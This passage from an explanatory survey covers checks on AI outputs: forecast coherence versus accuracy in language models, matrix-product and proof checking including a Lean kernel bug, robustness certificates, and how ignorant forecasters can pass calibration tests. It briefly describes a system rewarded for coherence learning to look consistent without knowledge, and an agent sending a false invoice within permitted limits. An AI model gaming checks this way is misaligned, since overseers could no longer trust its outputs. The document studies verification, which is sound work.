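Whether coherent forecasters are usually more accurate is a separate, empirical question. Paleka and colleagues studied it using resolved questions about events after the models' training data ended. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a language model wrote from news articles. GPT-4o then combined these into sets of related questions, for example by joining two with "and" or "or".

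Many such combinations would be absurd, like the chance that one company reaches a certain value given next year's rice harvest in Sri Lanka, so a language model rated how relevant the paired questions were to each other, and the researchers kept the highest-rated pairs. A second language-model check rejected sets whose questions lacked the intended logical relation. Most forecasters answered 5,000 sets covering ten rules, with each question in a separate query.

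The researchers compared 15 set-ups built on eight models, leaving out any that did worse than always answering 50%. The correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score, averaged over all rules, was 0.62 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.49 on those from news. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated slightly less with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38 respectively.

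Some rules predicted accuracy much better than others. The correlations were 0.92 and 0.71 for the conditional probability rule, but 0.60 and −0.36 for the negation rule. The negative correlation means that, on the news questions, forecasters with fewer negation errors tended to be slightly less accurate. With so few forecasters, correlations below about 0.5 can easily be due to chance, but the results suggest that a tester who picked a single simple rule could be badly misled.

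Andrews and Sarkar found a closer relation in 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for an unnamed stock and asked about the next day's return. The possible returns fell into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 different events, and the models gave a probability for each event in a separate query. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91. (Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have affected their accuracy.)

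Part of this relation follows from the theorem. If a bettor can guarantee a profit of 0.199, at least one of the 14 probabilities differs by at least 0.199 from its value in the nearest coherent forecast. Moving to that forecast would lower the average Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003. The models' average scores spanned a range of 0.019. The theorem therefore guarantees that severe incoherence reduces accuracy somewhat, but it does not explain why mildly incoherent models also differ in accuracy.

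A likely explanation for the link between accuracy and consistency is that stronger models do better at both. Training on outcomes can also improve both. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained on about 50,000 forecasting questions with known answers. Its consistency on long-range questions improved by 44% on Paleka and colleagues' arbitrage measure, although its training did not target consistency.

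### How incoherent newer models are

Newer models still break the coherence rules, and how badly depends on how the questions are asked. Andrews and Sarkar examined GPT-OSS-120B most closely because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials. When they put all 14 questions in one query, its incoherence almost vanished. Adding an irrelevant note, such as a remark that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%", could make the incoherence about ten times worse. Questions that linked two stocks or two days also increased it. Random variation explained little, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

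*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The test used 160 items, each with three possible labels, and asked Jev whether each label was right and whether it was not right. The sum of Jev's two answers differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. Across the three labels, its probabilities added up to 1.14.

They also tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B in two ways. When they took the probabilities from the model's first word, "yes" or "no", the average miss was 0.293, and the model rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When they asked it to write down its probabilities, the miss was 0.122. A coherence score therefore depends on both the model and how its probabilities are obtained, so anyone reporting a score needs to say which probabilities the test used.

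In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) asked 16 models how likely various plans were to succeed and, separately, to fail. No model's two answers added up to 100% on average. With answers of exactly 50% left out, the totals ranged from 92.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 116.6% for GLM-4.7-flash. When a scenario stated the probability, every model repeated it correctly. Five of the models also took a conjunction test and broke the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases.

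Cho and Koshiyama describe totals above 100% as optimism and totals below 100% as pessimism. But their score is the model's stated chances of success and failure added together, minus 100, so it stays the same if the two are swapped. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, and so does one that gives it a 15% chance of success and a 70% chance of failure. The score shows that the answers are incoherent, but judging whether the model overestimates the chance of success would require knowing how often such start-ups succeed. The paper also reports the average answers for success and failure separately, which gives a better idea of whether they lean towards optimism or pessimism.

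Coherence also differs from *calibration*, which requires that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave a Qwen model questions that take two steps to answer and measured its confidence by how often it repeated an answer in 16 attempts. In 31% of cases, it was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone, even when given the answer to the first step. They report that common methods of reducing calibration error left these violations of coherence unchanged.

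### Repairing a forecaster

If coherent forecasters tend to be accurate, forcing a forecaster to be coherent might improve it. Paleka and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini. For each question, their program wrote one or more related questions, asked the model for all the probabilities, and calculated the coherent set of probabilities that a bettor would use against them. It then returned that set's probability for the original question. Some versions repeated this procedure up to four times.

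| Rule enforced, after four rounds | Violation of that rule, before and after | Average violation of all ten rules | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Under the last rule, the probability of A must equal the average of its probabilities with and without B, weighted by how likely B is. Each repair reduced violations of the rule it enforced, but enforcing negation made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent with the other rules. The other two repairs improved accuracy a little, but the researchers conclude that there was no reliable benefit.

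This does not contradict the dominance theorem, which guarantees an improvement in the total score on all the related questions. The program kept only one of the answers, and the score on a single answer can get worse. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to A and 0.6 to not-A, and A is true. Changing both to 0.5 lowers the squared error on not-A from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the error on A from 0.16 to 0.25, so the total falls by 0.02.

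With squared error, the repaired probability of A is the average of *p* and 1 − *q*, the two probabilities of A that the model's answers imply. Its squared error is *d*²/4 lower than the average of theirs, but it can be higher than that of the better forecast. If the model handles negated questions badly, the repair averages a better forecast with a worse one. That may be why enforcing negation did harm, though Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

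FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, had more success with a different kind of repair. In its paper *The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a language model reviews related forecasts from nine agents and adjusts those that are inconsistent with each other. The agents that needed less adjustment were generally more accurate (rank correlation 0.85). On 1,430 questions, the repair improved every agent's Brier score by 0.0003 to 0.0031, and four of the improvements were statistically significant.

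But this repair uses more than the probability axioms. In one of the company's examples, an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are coherent, since Austria is one such country and 7 is less than 8, but they are implausible because Austria is an unlikely first target. The reviewing model uses knowledge of the world to judge this, and the improvement may come from that knowledge.

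The theorem will hold for any future system, but the correlation between coherence and accuracy might not. Researchers have mostly measured that correlation in models that weren't trained to be coherent. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system rewarded for coherence could learn to make its answers consistent without learning anything about the events it forecasts. Their repaired forecaster already improved on one measure of coherence without becoming more accurate. Its negation errors almost disappeared, but its Brier score rose, which means its forecasts got worse.

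### Coherence that takes time

No computer program can be fully coherent about mathematical statements. A coherent forecaster who is certain of the axioms of arithmetic must give probability 1 to every statement the axioms prove and 0 to every statement they refute. A program that always did this would separate the provable statements from the refutable ones, which logicians have proved no program can do.

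*Logical Induction* (2016) replaces this impossible standard with one that a program can meet over time. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the new standard using a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices, which it revises every day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a finite amount.

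Logical induction relaxes de Finetti's argument by considering only bettors with limited computing power and tolerating some mistakes. In de Finetti's version, a single possible Dutch book makes a forecaster incoherent. A logical inductor may offer some Dutch books, as long as no trader with limited computing power can exploit its mistakes without limit. Its prices approach coherence in the long run, and it can learn to predict patterns in mathematical statements long before it can prove them. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) notes that the framework also gives sensible probabilities to statements that can be neither proved nor refuted, with P(A) and P(not A) adding up to 1.

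The logical induction criterion does not constrain prices on any particular day. A logical inductor could give 0.6 to both a statement and its negation today, and a trader could make a million dollars from its errors before it improved. Changing the prices on any finite number of days changes a trader's profit by only a finite amount, so a logical inductor would still be one after the change. Any finite record of prices is therefore compatible with the criterion, and no test transcript can show whether a system meets it. Showing that requires a proof about the program itself.

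## Checks that prove correctness when the task is fully formal

When the definition of a task determines which answers are right, as the rules of arithmetic determine every sum and product, a check can prove that an answer is correct or show that a wrong answer would almost certainly have failed the check. Coherent forecasts, by contrast, can be badly wrong, because the probability axioms do not determine which events will happen.

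### Checking a matrix product with random vectors

A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying the numbers in one row of a matrix A by the matching numbers in one column of a matrix B, then adding the results, gives one entry in the product of A and B. If both matrices have *n* rows and *n* columns, the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications, or a trillion when *n* is 10,000.

Suppose a cloud provider multiplies two *n* × *n* matrices, A and B, and returns a matrix C. In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a way to check whether AB = C without repeating the calculation. The customer draws a random vector *r* of *n* zeros and ones, multiplies B by *r*, then multiplies A by the result. The customer also multiplies C by *r*. If C is right, A(B*r*) and C*r* are equal for every *r*.

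For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2). The product has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8), but the provider returns 9 instead of 8. For a vector (*r*₁, *r*₂), the second number in A(B*r*) is 10*r*₁ + 8*r*₂, and the second number in C*r* is 10*r*₁ + 9*r*₂. They differ whenever *r*₂ is 1, so the check catches the error for half of the possible vectors.

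*Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) gives a version of the proof for larger matrices. Let E = C − AB. If C is wrong, some row of E contains a nonzero entry *e*. C passes only if that row multiplied by *r* gives zero. With the other entries of *r* held fixed, changing the entry that multiplies *e* from 0 to 1 changes the result by *e*, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most one half, and twenty independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576.

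Each round multiplies a matrix by a vector three times, which takes *n*² ordinary multiplications each time. For *n* = 10,000, twenty rounds take about 6 billion multiplications instead of a trillion. Recalculating a few randomly chosen entries would be a much weaker check because it would almost always miss a single wrong entry among 100 million.

"One in a million" is the chance that a wrong product would pass. The chance that a product that passed is wrong also depends on how often the provider returns wrong products. If a provider always returns wrong products, very few will pass, but all of those will be wrong.

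The provider must also commit to C before the customer draws *r*. In the small example, a provider who knew that *r* would be (1, 0) could put any numbers in the second column of C and still pass the check. The paper on trusted hardware adds that the customer must then use the same matrices that passed the check, because otherwise a system could verify one product and use another.

*Maverick* (2026), a paper on verifying the calculations of language models, describes a stronger version for exact arithmetic in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. If the entries of *r* are drawn from a field with a billion elements, a wrong product passes a single round with probability at most one in a billion. The method saves no work when B is a single vector, because the check then takes about as much computation as the multiplication.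 This is often the case in language models, which multiply a large matrix of weights by one vector at a time as they generate text. Even when the check is practical, it shows only that the provider did the arithmetic the model's weights require, not that the model's answer is true.

### Testing whether a function is linear

Freivalds' check verifies a single matrix product. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that gives information about a function's answers on nearly all inputs, including inputs the tester never tried.

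The test applies to functions that take *n* bits and return one bit. Addition works bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. A function *f* is *linear* if *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*) for every pair of inputs. Every linear function adds up a fixed set of the input bits, such as the first and the third. The tester picks *x* and *y* at random, runs the function on *x*, *y* and *x* + *y*, and checks the equation.

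The equation is a metamorphic relation, but here passing the test has a positive meaning. If *f* fails on a fraction ε of all pairs, it differs from some linear function on at most a fraction ε of inputs. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give a proof that compares *f* with every linear function at once. For a selection *S* of bits, let *d*_S be the fraction of inputs on which *f* differs from the linear function that adds up those bits, and let *c*_S = 1 − 2*d*_S. The fraction of pairs that pass turns out to be

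1/2 + 1/2 × (the sum of *c*_S³ over all selections *S*).

The squares *c*_S² add up to 1, so the sum of the cubes cannot exceed the largest *c*_S. If a fraction 1 − ε of pairs pass, the sum of the cubes is 1 − 2ε. The largest *c*_S is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, so the corresponding *d*_S is at most ε.

A tester does not know ε but can bound it by sampling. If *f* differed from every linear function on more than 1% of inputs, each random pair would have more than a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that 300 pairs all pass would be less than 5%.

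The test does not identify which linear function *f* is close to. All 2*ⁿ* linear functions pass every time, including the one that always returns 0. To identify the right function, somebody must supply trusted values of it. Values at the *n* inputs that contain a single 1 are enough, because every other input is a sum of these. For ten-bit inputs, ten trusted values pick out one of 1,024 linear functions.

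Checking that a program computes one particular linear function can take even fewer trusted values, because two different linear functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. A program that agrees with the wrong linear function on at least 99% of inputs gives the intended answer on at most 51%. The probability that it matches the trusted answers at twenty random inputs is less than two in a million, however large *n* is.

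The same structure can repair wrong answers. To find the right value at *x*, one adds *f*(*y*) and *f*(*x* + *y*) for a random *y*. O'Donnell and Tan show that if *f* differs from a linear function on a fraction ε of inputs, the sum equals that function's value at *x* with probability at least 1 − 2ε. This works even if *f* is wrong at *x*, because *y* and *x* + *y* are each equally likely to be any input.

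### Program checkers

Blum proposed checking programs in this way whenever they run. A *program checker* receives a program, an input and a confidence level *k*, and may run the program on other inputs. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) quotes his definition. If the program is right on every input, the checker must return "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2*ᵏ*. If the program is wrong on the given input, the checker must return "buggy" with at least that probability. If the program is right on the given input but wrong on others, the checker may return either verdict, so "buggy" does not always mean the program's answer for that input is wrong.

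Kompella and Adleman point out that such a checker can catch errors from the hardware and operating system as well as the software, since it examines the actual output. It also works for any other program that solves the same problem. To be useful, it has to run faster than a program that solves the problem from scratch.

Their own checker is for modular exponentiation, which the widely used RSA encryption system relies on. This operation finds the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *m*. The checker's main relation is *aᵇ* × *aᶠ* = *aᵇ*⁺*ᶠ*, with both sides reduced to their remainders. For example, with *a* = 3 and *m* = 7, the remainders for the exponents 2, 3 and 5 are 2, 6 and 5. The product 2 × 6 = 12 leaves a remainder of 5, which matches the remainder for exponent 5.

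A program that always returned 1 would also satisfy this relation, since 1 × 1 = 1. The checker therefore first confirms that the program returns 1 for *a*⁰ and *a* for *a*¹. It then tests longer exponents, doubling their length at each stage and relying on the shorter ones it has already tested, and finally checks the answer the user asked for. The number of multiplications the checker needs grows with the logarithm of the exponent's length, while the number needed to calculate the answer directly grows with the length itself.

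These two trusted cases serve the same purpose as the trusted values in the linearity test. They follow from the definition of a power, so they require no outside knowledge.

### Interactive proofs with an untrusted prover

In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. Thaler's *A Crash Course on Fast Interactive Proofs* gives two requirements. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* means that the verifier will probably reject a false statement, even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

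For example, suppose the prover claims that two networks are different, not just two drawings of the same network. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one, relabels its points at random, shows the result to the prover, and asks which network it came from. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks are different, but if they are the same, the relabelled network contains no clue, so no strategy can do better than guessing. A prover who answers correctly twenty times in a row has given strong evidence for the claim, even if the verifier doesn't know how to tell such networks apart.

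A fast verifier can use an interactive proof to check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, no matter how long the solution takes. This theorem is known as IP = PSPACE. Thaler (2023) writes in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* that a mobile phone could, in principle, monitor an untrusted supercomputer. For decades the methods were far too slow to use, and they still require a lot of computation, mainly from the prover.

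*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) treats a language model as the prover and a person as the verifier. In its example, an organiser tests the model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts by picking one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random and checking it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, this check finds it with probability at least 1/*J*, regardless of the model's arguments.

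Random checks help less with schedules than with matrices. If a schedule breaks one of its 100 requirements, the organiser must check 95 of them to have a 95% chance of finding the conflict, which is nearly as much work as checking them all. This is because a conflict shows up only when the organiser checks the requirement it breaks. Freivalds' check does much better because every entry of C can affect the result of a single round.

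People also make mistakes when checking. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a reviewer rejects the claim as soon as a check fails, so every extra check gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly in 98% of rounds, their bound guarantees only a 67% chance that a true claim survives twenty rounds. Their framework also leaves out statements with no definite truth value, which excludes many of the questions people ask language models.

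### The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians already accept results from an untrusted prover in this way. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a *formal proof* as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Writing one used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

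On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines in Lean, a language for formal proofs. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

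Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis did not require anyone to read its 17 million lines or trust Claude. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the *kernel*, which must check every proof. A correct kernel will reject an invalid step even if whatever helped write the proof was faulty or dishonest. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that one independent checker, con-leche, accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a powerful computer, although the exported file was about 62 gigabytes.

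Sutherland also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because someone could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. As long as the checking software works, the formal statement is therefore guaranteed to follow from these axioms by Lean's rules.

Proof-checking software has sometimes failed. In July 2026, a researcher published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean's kernel accepted it. According to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), the false proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. It also got past a week-old version of an independent checker, which had a different bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

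Lean now comes with con-leche, a proof checker that has itself been proved correct. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that Claude wrote both the checker and its correctness proof, under close human supervision. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it cannot accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. A bug in the software that compiles con-leche could still undermine this guarantee, so the developers also made a version in another programming language. The guarantee also depends partly on Lean's original kernel, which checked the correctness proof. A false proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past several checkers written by different people in different languages.

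### Confirming what the theorem says

A kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement. It cannot check that the statement means what people think it means. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the mathematics blog Xena, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* ≠ *cⁿ*.

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody will be able to prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement trivially true is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no number would meet the condition, and the kernel would rightly accept a very short proof.

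The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib states in one line that if zeta is 0 at a complex number *s*, then the real part of *s* is 1/2, unless *s* is a negative even number or 1. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because zeta is 0 at all of them. The number 1 is an exception because zeta has no value there, but a function in Lean must return something for every input. A reader has to know some mathematics to see that these exceptions are the right ones.

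Experts in Lean and number theory had examined this statement carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes it, so it existed well before the proof did. Alpöge and Claude could not have changed it to make their task easier, just as Freivalds' provider cannot change C after seeing the random vector. Two separate programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matches Mathlib's statement exactly.

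Other results have had less scrutiny. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to the Xena post, 290 theorems have such code, but in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

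The statement can also be too long to check at a glance. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and it describes the existence of the proof as the best evidence that they are right. This evidence is reasonable, since a careless mistake would probably make the theorem false and so impossible to prove. But the proof would not expose a mistake that changed the theorem's meaning and left it true.

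### Non-interference

A proof about a program can cover every input, including those that no tester would think of trying. *Non-interference* is a security property that often calls for such a proof. It requires that a program's secret inputs have no effect on its public outputs. If *P*(*s*, *u*) is the public output for the secret input *s* and the public input *u*, then

*P*(*s*, *u*) = *P*(*s*′, *u*) for all *s*, *s*′ and *u*.

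Noninterference, the property that secret inputs don't affect public outputs, is a relation between pairs of runs, so no single run can violate it. Suppose a payroll program prints the number of employees, and the salaries are secret. If it prints 42, that output alone doesn't show whether the salaries affected it. If it prints 43 after someone changes only a salary, the two runs prove a leak. A metamorphic test can check a sample of such pairs, but a proof covers all of them.

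One way to prove that a program keeps secret information out of its public variables is to label every variable "secret" or "public" and check the program's text against two rules. The program must not store anything calculated from a secret in a public variable, and it must not change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The second rule catches instructions such as "if the salary is over 100,000, print 1, and otherwise print 0", which don't copy the salary but do reveal something about it. If a program obeys both rules, any two runs that start with the same public values will have the same public values after each change to a public variable, however much their secrets differ.

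The rules reject some safe programs, such as one that prints a salary minus itself, which is always 0. The property is also too strict for some useful programs. A login page has to reveal whether a password is correct, so its developers must make an exception, and someone has to judge which exceptions are acceptable. The proof also covers only the outputs in the formal description. If the program takes longer to handle high salaries, anyone who times it can learn about them, even though the printed output reveals nothing about them.

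### Robustness certificates

A *robustness certificate* guarantees that changing a given input by less than a certain amount cannot alter the label a classifier assigns to it. The certificate proves this for all such changes, while an invariance test tries only some of them.

Proving this for a neural network is hard because there can be so many cases to check. Many networks consist of units that calculate the larger of 0 and some number *z*. If small changes to the input can push *z* to either side of 0, the verifier has two cases to consider for that unit, and each additional such unit can double the total. Fifty such units can produce more than a thousand trillion cases. Faster methods calculate a range of possible values for each unit and pass these ranges through the network. They never certify a false claim, but they often fail to certify a true one. For example, if two units always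 have the same value, somewhere between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a method that uses only the two ranges gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

For language models, work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly aimed at weaker guarantees. *Containment Verification* describes several tools that bound how often a model breaks a rule when its inputs come from a specified distribution. One of them, BEAVER (2025), gives mathematically sound bounds for properties such as correct formatting or not leaking personal data. Another, Lumos (2026), can express tests of models that interpret images for self-driving cars, and it gives statistical certificates. These methods can be applied to large models, but a bound on how often a model breaks a rule is a much weaker guarantee than a proof for every input.

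*Randomized smoothing* gets around the number of cases by changing the classifier. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let *p*_A be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and *p*_B an upper bound on the probability of any other label. The label then stays the same for every change to the input shorter than

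*R* = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.9 and *p*_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

The formula comes from bounding the effect of a change of length *d*, which shifts the distribution of noisy copies by *d*/σ standard deviations. Whatever the size or design of the original network, this shift lowers Φ⁻¹ of the leading label's probability by at most *d*/σ and raises that of a rival by at most the same amount. The gap between them shrinks by at most 2*d*/σ, so the leading label stays ahead as long as *d* is less than *R*.

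In practice, the tester has to estimate *p*_A by sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the tester can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that *p*_A is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 1.23 for σ = 0.5. This estimate requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, because the tester generates the noise.

A radius of 0.64 is small for an image. Suppose a colour image has 224 × 224 pixels, with brightness values from 0 to 1. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over the image alters each value by less than half of one of the 255 steps in which computers usually store brightness. Shifting a detailed image sideways by one pixel would usually be a larger change. Like invariance tests, the certificate also does not show whether the original label was right.

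### Permitted outputs and their effects

Developers can also prove that the software around an AI agent stays within limits on its interface, such as a list of permitted actions, whatever the model outputs.

Proofs like these need no world model because their specifications mention only inputs, outputs and mathematical objects. The verifier can completely describe everything that determines whether *r* exposes an error in C, whether a salary affects a printed number, or whether an email address is on an approved list. But an agent that may write only to approved addresses can still send one of them a false invoice without violating the specification. Whether the recipient pays it depends on people and procedures outside the software, so a specification that ruled out the loss would have to describe them.

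## How a system can pass structural tests without knowing the truth

Unlike the rules of arithmetic, calibration and coherence allow many different sets of answers, and a forecaster can satisfy them without knowing anything about the events. Economists and statisticians in a field called *expert testing* have found that an ignorant forecaster can pass almost any practical test that a real expert reliably passes. Consistency has the same weakness when researchers use it to find the truth in a language model or to train one.

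### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster is calibrated if the chances they state match how often the events happen. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, point out that a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every day correctly with certainty. A forecaster who says 90% before each rainy day and 10% before each dry day is not calibrated, although these forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

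Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows no meteorology can be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. The forecaster has to choose some forecasts at random. Otherwise, an adversary who controlled the weather and knew the forecaster's rule could make it rain exactly when the forecast was below 50%, so it would rain on every day given a 30% chance. When the forecast is random, the adversary has to choose the day's weather without knowing the forecast.

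Pomatto's *Calibration and Approachability* gives a version simple enough to run by hand. The forecaster can say only "25%" or "75%", and aims for rain on no more than half of the 25% days and at least half of the 75% days. Two running totals track how far the forecasts are from meeting each goal. On a 25% day, the total *E* rises by ½ if it rains and falls by ½ if it doesn't. On a 75% day, the total *D* falls by ½ if it rains and rises by ½ if it doesn't. If *D* is zero or less, the forecaster says 75%. Otherwise, if *E* is zero or less, the forecaster says 25%. If both are positive, the forecaster says 25% with probability *D*/(*D* + *E*) and 75% with probability *E*/(*D* + *E*).

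To see why this works, suppose both totals are positive and it rains. If the forecast was 25%, *E*² grows by *E* + ¼. If it was 75%, *D*² changes by −*D* + ¼. The average change in *E*² + *D*² is therefore

*E* × *D*/(*D* + *E*) − *D* × *E*/(*D* + *E*) + ¼ = ¼.

On a dry day the signs are reversed, and the average is again ¼. When one of the totals is zero or less, the forecaster's choice can add at most ¼ to the squares of the positive totals. After *T* days, a positive total is therefore typically no larger than √*T*/2, which is 50 after 10,000 days. If the forecaster said 25% on 5,000 of those days, it typically rained on no more than about 51% of them. A similar rule works with more finely spaced forecasts.

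A tester can make calibration harder by checking selected days separately. Suppose two dry days and two rainy days alternate forever. A constant 50% forecast of rain passes on all days together, on the odd days and on the even days, but fails on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains. However, Foster and Vohra's 2011 survey describes a proof that one randomized scheme can eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. The scheme's past forecasts will match the past weather, but its next forecast may still be uninformative.

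### The manipulability theorem

An ignorant forecaster can also pass tests other than calibration. Suppose a test takes a forecast and a sequence of outcomes, and returns "pass" or "fail" by a deadline. Suppose also that a forecaster who reports the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are. *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) proves that a forecaster who knows how the test works, but nothing about what it is testing, can then pass on any sequence of outcomes with a probability as close to 95% as desired.

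The proof uses a game between the forecaster, who wins by passing the test, and an adversary, who chooses the outcomes. Both may randomize. Suppose the adversary must first announce a lottery over sequences of weather, such as "all dry with probability 0.3, alternating with probability 0.7". Whatever the lottery, the forecaster can report the weather probabilities it implies. Those are the true probabilities, so the forecaster has at least a 95% chance of passing.

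Now suppose the forecaster moves first by announcing a lottery over forecasts, and the adversary responds with the worst possible weather. According to the *minimax theorem*, the order of moves makes no difference in games like this one, because announcing a lottery does not reveal which forecast it will select. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who announces "one-third each" gives the opponent no advantage. So there must be one lottery over forecasts that passes about 95% of the time against every sequence. The deadline matters because it gives the game the mathematical continuity that the theorem requires.

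Pomatto (2021), in *Testable forecasts*, shows what such a lottery can look like. The tester has a benchmark forecast and passes anyone who gave the actual sequence of outcomes a higher probability than the benchmark did. Take two days of weather and a benchmark that gives each of the four possible sequences a probability of 25%. The forecaster picks one sequence at random, says that it is impossible, and gives each of the other three a probability of one-third. This beats the benchmark unless the chosen sequence is the one that occurs, so the forecaster passes 75% of the time whatever the weather. Over ten days there are 1,024 sequences, and the same trick fails only once in 1,024 attempts. (Sandroni's theorem does not cover this test, which would fail an expert whose true probabilities happened to equal the benchmark. But it shows how a forecaster can look better than a rival by making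 a bold claim chosen at random.)

Keeping the test secret does not help much. Foster and Vohra observe that a forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known ones, and if each of those reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, so does the mixture. Scoring rules such as the Brier score are good for comparing two forecasters. But to decide whether one forecaster's score is good enough, the tester must know how predictable the events are, because a score that would be excellent for earthquakes might be terrible for sunrises.

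The theorem proves that a successful lottery exists, but not that anyone can find it in reasonable time. *The Complexity of Forecast Testing* (Fortnow and Vohra, 2009) describes a fast test that an ignorant forecaster can fool only by solving very hard computational problems. The outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors, and the test fails anyone who did not give correct factorizations a high probability. This difficulty does not protect calibration tests, which a forecaster can fool with the two running totals above.

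### Ways out, and what they cost

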